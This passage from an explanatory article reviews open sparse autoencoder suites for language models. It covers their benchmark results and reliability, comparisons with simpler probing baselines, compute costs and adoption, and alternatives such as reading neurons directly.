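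At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction fidelity on Gemma 2 2B, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing (a ReLU variant) and plain ReLU. Although Matryoshka ranked fifth on fidelity, at an L0 between 40 and 200 it did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, which were most of the tasks. Ranking the SAEs by fidelity would therefore not have identified the best one for those tasks.

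Wider SAEs generally reconstructed better and had more interpretable latents, but most kinds got worse on absorption and SCR as they grew from 4K to 65K latents. Matryoshka SAEs mostly improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the decline, so the widest SAE in a suite may be a poor choice for someone who wants a single latent for a broad concept. They found that an L0 of 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise across tasks.

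These results support Gemma Scope 2's use of Matryoshka training, but SAEBench came out before that suite and tested a BatchTopK version of Matryoshka. Matryoshka also had no advantage on SCR with Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions only weakly.

Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its quality tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends dropping two of them, SCR and TPP. In an artificial setting with known features, an SAE built from those features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the tests deleted 500 latents from SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. TPP was also very noisy. When it deleted ten latents, scores from repeated runs on one unchanged Gemma Scope SAE had a standard deviation of 39% of their average.

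That removes two of the five tests on which Matryoshka led. Sparse probing was the most reliable, especially a newer version with 113 datasets instead of five. Even that version did not reliably distinguish close variants of one design, so small differences between SAEs on these tests deserve little weight.

### The same tests on three releases

To measure noise, Chanin also ran the tests five times each on four residual stream SAEs from different releases. The averages are the nearest thing to a direct comparison of released SAEs:

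| SAE | Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, 16K | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.820 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, 65K | 0.763 | 0.722 | 0.839 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B, 32K | 0.742 | 0.782 | 0.860 |
| GPT-2 small, 32K | 0.690 | 0.700 | 0.868 |

The ranking of the SAEs depends on the test. Gemma Scope leads on the test with 113 datasets, and Llama Scope leads on the one with five. The GPT-2 SAE is last on both but first on interpretability. Most of these gaps are larger than the noise between runs, but the cause could be the language model rather than the SAE. If GPT-2 barely represents a concept, no SAE can find a good latent for it. A fairer comparison would measure how much worse each SAE performs than a probe on the same model's raw activations.

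Researchers can also compare patterns instead of levels. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) tested 27 pretrained SAEs for eight models, including Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, by changing the wording or surroundings of 1,000 prompts. It divided each SAE's responses by that SAE's average. In all 27, adding context or a formatting wrapper changed latents more than small local edits did. This shows that a finding about latents can hold across releases, though it doesn't show which SAE is better.

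### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

Comparing SAEs only with each other doesn't show whether they work better than methods that don't use SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. On RAVEL, for example, a supervised method trained directly on Gemma 2 2B's activations scored 0.87, while the two Gemma Scope SAEs in Chanin's audit scored about 0.70. The SAEs beat probes on individual coordinates of the residual stream, but that is a weak baseline because single coordinates seldom represent one concept.

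*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, is the main test of SAEs for probing and the source of the 113 datasets. The team included two of Gemma Scope's developers and used Gemma Scope SAEs. They compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations, in three conditions where one might expect a sparse description to help: few training examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes did worse in all three.

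Other studies have reported SAE classifiers that beat their baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, found that such results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. One positive result on Gemma compared SAE classifiers with a probe that saw only the last token's activation. In the 2025 probing study, SAE probes that pooled latents over a whole text also seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank once the ordinary probes could pool too. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because the positive study had also examined it.

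Another reported test involved controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers in. Adding a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for the SAE version. The two methods were applied at different layers, so we can't attribute the gap to the SAE alone.

The best case for SAEs is that they can help researchers who don't yet know what to look for. A supervised probe needs a target and labelled examples, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidate concepts to explore. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that such exploration can be useful even where probes predict better. But it only tells people about the model if the latents reflect something the model represents.

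Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned whether the usual tests can establish that. They trained their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B instead of using a released suite, and also trained three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed at random values. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

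The soft-frozen SAEs came close to normal SAEs on every test. With BatchTopK, they scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and matched or exceeded the normal SAEs' RAVEL scores. With JumpReLU at an L0 of 160, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal SAEs.

This result is less damning than the word "random" suggests, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new, learned components. The versions with a completely fixed encoder or decoder did clearly worse on some tests. They explained only about 60% of the variance, and the fixed-decoder version scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. On probing with one latent, however, even fixed random directions could match a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance,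 since among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with any given concept.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%, but its K equaled the true average number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. In another artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, TopK's recovery fell from 98% to 23% when K rose from 20 to 50.

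Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Chanin's audit supports that reading. Chanin replaced all the weights of a 16K-wide Gemma Scope SAE with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same. The untrained SAE scored much lower than the original: 0.745 against 0.881 on probing, 0.694 against 0.790 on interpretability, and 0.291 against 0.697 on RAVEL.

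Chanin then kept the original encoder and shuffled the decoder, so every latent had another latent's direction. The probing and interpretability scores didn't change, because those tests depend only on when a latent fires. The score on RAVEL, which edits the model through the decoder, fell to 0.290. A good label on a latent is therefore no evidence that its direction is right, and anyone planning to steer a model with a released SAE would need to test the direction separately.

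## Who uses the releases, and do they lower the compute barrier?

Google DeepMind's suites attract the most visible attention, but likes on Hugging Face are weak evidence of how many people do research with them. The landing page for Gemma Scope had 163 likes in May 2025, ten months after the release. The page for Llama Scope had 19 in September 2025, eleven months after its release. The gap is partly due to audience size, since Google's account had 13,400 followers and the Fudan group's had 208. The page for Gemma Scope 2 had 70 likes in March 2026, after about three months.

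Hugging Face also counts the models on its site whose pages cite a given paper. It listed eight for the paper by Lieberum and colleagues in March 2026 and one for *Llama Scope* in June 2026. These aren't scholarly citations, and the count misses studies that use an SAE without uploading a model.

Download counts don't measure use well either. McDougall and colleagues keep the Gemma Scope 2 weights in separate repositories, and Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for the landing page that links to them. Even a complete count would exclude people who use the SAEs through a website.

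SAELens, the common loader for these releases, had 1,220 GitHub stars in February 2026, according to SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch*. Stars are bookmarks, and the count covers users of every release. However, Decode Research uses a Gemma Scope SAE as the first example in the SAELens documentation, so many newcomers probably start with that suite. Google DeepMind also said that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, would replace the first Gemma Scope with the second in its material.

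In late November 2026, Neuronpedia hosted SAEs from every release compared here, including OpenAI's, EleutherAI's, Goodfire's and Alibaba's. Both Gemma Scopes were among its nine featured releases, but most of the others were newer kinds of tool, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. A hosted release is easy to reach, but hosting isn't evidence of how often people open it.

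### Research built on the suites

Outside researchers have used the suites heavily to test SAEs. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks relied on Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Mei and Ma, a team of two, could cover eight models because other people had trained the SAEs.

Several of the results are unfavourable to SAEs, including the probing study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. The Stanford NLP Group used Gemma Scope in AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection that Neuronpedia also hosts. The group found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

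Such results are still an argument for open releases. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same checks on its GPT-4 SAE. With Gemma Scope, outsiders could find where the method falls short without first spending months on training or raising the suspicion that they had trained their SAEs badly.

McDougall and colleagues credit the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on identifying secrets a model has learned, and on training safer models. This is the developers' own account, and it doesn't distinguish outside teams' work from Google's.

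### The cost of one SAE and of a suite

Lieberum and colleagues give enough detail to estimate what one SAE costs. An SAE with 128K latents trained on 8 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, and with well-optimized code each batch took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips:

8 billion ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1.95 million batches

1.95 million × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds ≈ 24 hours

That is about 195 chip-hours, within reach of many university groups, but it excludes the resources needed to produce the activations. For 8 billion tokens, the activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB. Keeping the chips busy requires reading them from disk at more than 1 GiB per second.

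A group that wants only one SAE can avoid storing activations by running the language model during training, but it must then rerun the model whenever it changes a training setting. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. DeepMind's team stored them so that it could retrain SAEs with different levels of sparsity.

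Training a suite takes far more compute than training one SAE. Covering three sites in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B requires 126 SAEs, even at one width and one sparsity level. Training them one after another would occupy the same eight chips for more than four months. Gemma Scope as a whole took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and about 20 PiB of storage. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters.

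How much compute a suite saves therefore depends on the project. Someone who wants to steer a model at one layer saves perhaps a day of training, plus the compute needed to generate the activations. The saving is far larger for circuit tracing, which requires a transcoder at every layer before the research can start.

Cross-layer transcoders take still more compute to train. Each latent can write to every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the compute in a simple implementation. McDougall and colleagues used code that skips inactive latents, so their compute grew only roughly linearly. They also started training from the finished single-layer models, which a team without a suite wouldn't have.

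Users can do some tracing work without their own hardware. Neuronpedia runs a browser tool that takes a prompt and draws a graph of the latents behind the model's output. This tool is the strongest support for the claim that open releases help people without large computing budgets.

### Small teams that train their own

Several small teams have nevertheless trained their own SAEs on far less data than DeepMind used. Kroonen AI (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, used a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs. Collecting activations for 50 million tokens and training an SAE on them took about four hours. At the reported collection speed of 5,440 tokens per second, the same card would need 17 days to collect activations for 8 billion tokens, not counting training.

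Kroonen AI trained a second SAE on a version of the model fine-tuned to have a personality, and looked for latents that appeared only there. Some differences between the two SAEs may be artifacts of the separate training runs. The model card gives neither an L0 nor a delta loss, so it's hard to tell how sparse or faithful the SAE is. It had nine downloads in the preceding month.

Other small projects are closer to suites. *REINS-SAE* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making models refuse harmful requests, released 56 SAEs, one for the residual stream at each layer of two Qwen3.5 models. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a model newer than any in Alibaba's own suite. Its developer used the SAEs to choose which information to give a small "draft" model, which speeds up code generation by proposing tokens for the large model to accept or reject. Masking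 the 1,000 latents most relevant to code cut acceptance of the draft's tokens by 18.3%, while masking random latents had almost no effect.

| SAEs | Number | Width | Training tokens for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B, wider full set | 126, at several sparsity levels | 128K | 8 billion |
| Ding and colleagues | 56 | 16K and 20K | 350 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | 64 | 40K | 110 million |
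| Kroonen AI | 1 | 16K | 50 million |

The 64 SAEs for Qwen3.8 together processed about 7 billion tokens, fewer than a single 128K-wide Gemma Scope SAE. Their reconstructions don't look obviously worse. Their FVU ranges from 0.06 to 0.23 depending on the layer, while Ding and colleagues report averages of about 0.10 and 0.11 for their two models, with 128 active latents per token. The texts and models differ too much to rank the SAEs, and none of these numbers measures how many rare concepts an SAE has missed. Ding and colleagues also warn that such checks don't establish what any individual latent means.

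The small projects could also choose training text to suit their purpose. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of Qwen3.5 2B, but Ding and colleagues trained their own SAEs for that model, which may be partly because they wanted to include 50 million tokens from two safety datasets. Specializing can make SAEs worse at reconstructing other kinds of text. The Qwen3.8 developer found that SAEs from an earlier stage, with 50 million coding tokens, reconstructed the model's written reasoning better than the final ones did.

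So a team that knows which model and layers it needs can often manage without DeepMind's budget. Large suites are still useful, though, because none of these three projects includes transcoders or attention SAEs, the tools circuit tracing needs most.

### Models that no suite covers

A free suite also gives researchers a reason to study the models it covers, even if another model would suit their question better. We can't tell how strong this effect is, since small open models would attract research anyway. When no suite fits their question, researchers still need the compute to train their own autoencoders.

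Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, ran into this when they studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained their own SAE, with 64K latents, on a billion tokens of the model's layer 19 activations. Their preprint dates from March 2025. The Hugging Face profile of a Llama Scope developer, *Zhengfu He*, shows that material for Llama Scope R1 existed by April 2025, so the two projects probably overlapped.

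The original Llama Scope was already available, but its SAEs are for the model before reasoning training. They wouldn't have been enough for Galichin and colleagues, who found that the latents they were interested in appear only after that training.

The researchers looked for latents that fire around words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Amplifying one of these raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%. The best gains on two other tests were smaller, from 93.2% to 95.4% on MATH-500 and from 50% to 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

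The AIME result is less impressive than it sounds, because the gain is only four of 30 problems and comes from the best of seven reported latents. Galichin and colleagues emphasize that steering lengthens the model's reasoning, but steering with this latent slightly shortened it. Still, the study shows that an academic team could do substantial work with an SAE trained on an eighth as many tokens as most Gemma Scope SAEs.

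Suites also become outdated as newer models replace the ones they cover. Gemma Scope's models are two generations old, and Qwen3.8 has already superseded the models in Qwen-Scope. Volunteers fill some of the gaps, sometimes with newer methods. Chanin's *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, for example, provides Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2, whose official suite predates that technique. An old suite can remain useful for research on methods, where it helps if many people have studied the same model, but it is much less useful to someone who has to explain the behaviour of a current model.

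### Hosted tools can close

Research that depends on a hosted service can be cut off if the service closes. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* described the SAEs as the basis of Ember, the company's interface for exploring and controlling models. Goodfire later closed its public demo and the programming interface. It had released the SAE weights separately, so anyone with enough hardware can still use them. Neuronpedia still listed the 70B SAE in November 2026.

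But a closure most hurts people without that hardware, because a 70-billion-parameter model is expensive to run even when its SAE is free. Neuronpedia could close too, as it depends on grants and donations. Its software is open source, which would make it easier for someone else to take over, but they would have to pay for the servers.

### DeepMind's change of priorities

DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2 after making basic SAE research a lower priority. Over the preceding year, the team had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now tries to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and chooses those where it has an advantage over other groups.

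McDougall and colleagues give positive reasons for the release. They point to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study models and trace circuits, and say the quality of research based on the first suite encouraged them. A team can think that improving SAEs is a poor use of its own time and still think that others will benefit from a good set of them, particularly since few other groups could afford to make one.

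The change matters more for future releases. If the largest provider of free suites has other priorities, researchers can't count on a Gemma Scope 3, and the compute barrier would return for each new generation of models.

### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Recent work at Goodfire raises the possibility that researchers could do without SAEs for some purposes. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay presenting a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. On this view, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things first responded to one concept and later to neighbouring ones too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

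Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The shares depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their neurons are hidden units inside MLPs, not coordinates of the residual stream. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage.

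That accuracy is for distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from similar passages that don't activate it. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

If these results hold up, a researcher could trace MLP computations without training transcoders or waiting for someone to release them. But MLP neurons wouldn't directly replace SAEs on the residual stream or attention outputs. *ICA Lens*, by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and colleagues, offers a method for activations more generally that needs less compute than training SAEs. It uses independent component analysis, an older statistical method, to find directions that respond selectively to particular words, topics or contexts.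 *ICA Lens* suggests trying this method before a large SAE.

Shared work is still necessary with either approach. A model comes with its neurons but not with descriptions of them. Producing those descriptions is expensive, and so is having AI agents run experiments on millions of neurons. In November 2026, Neuronpedia published data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community.
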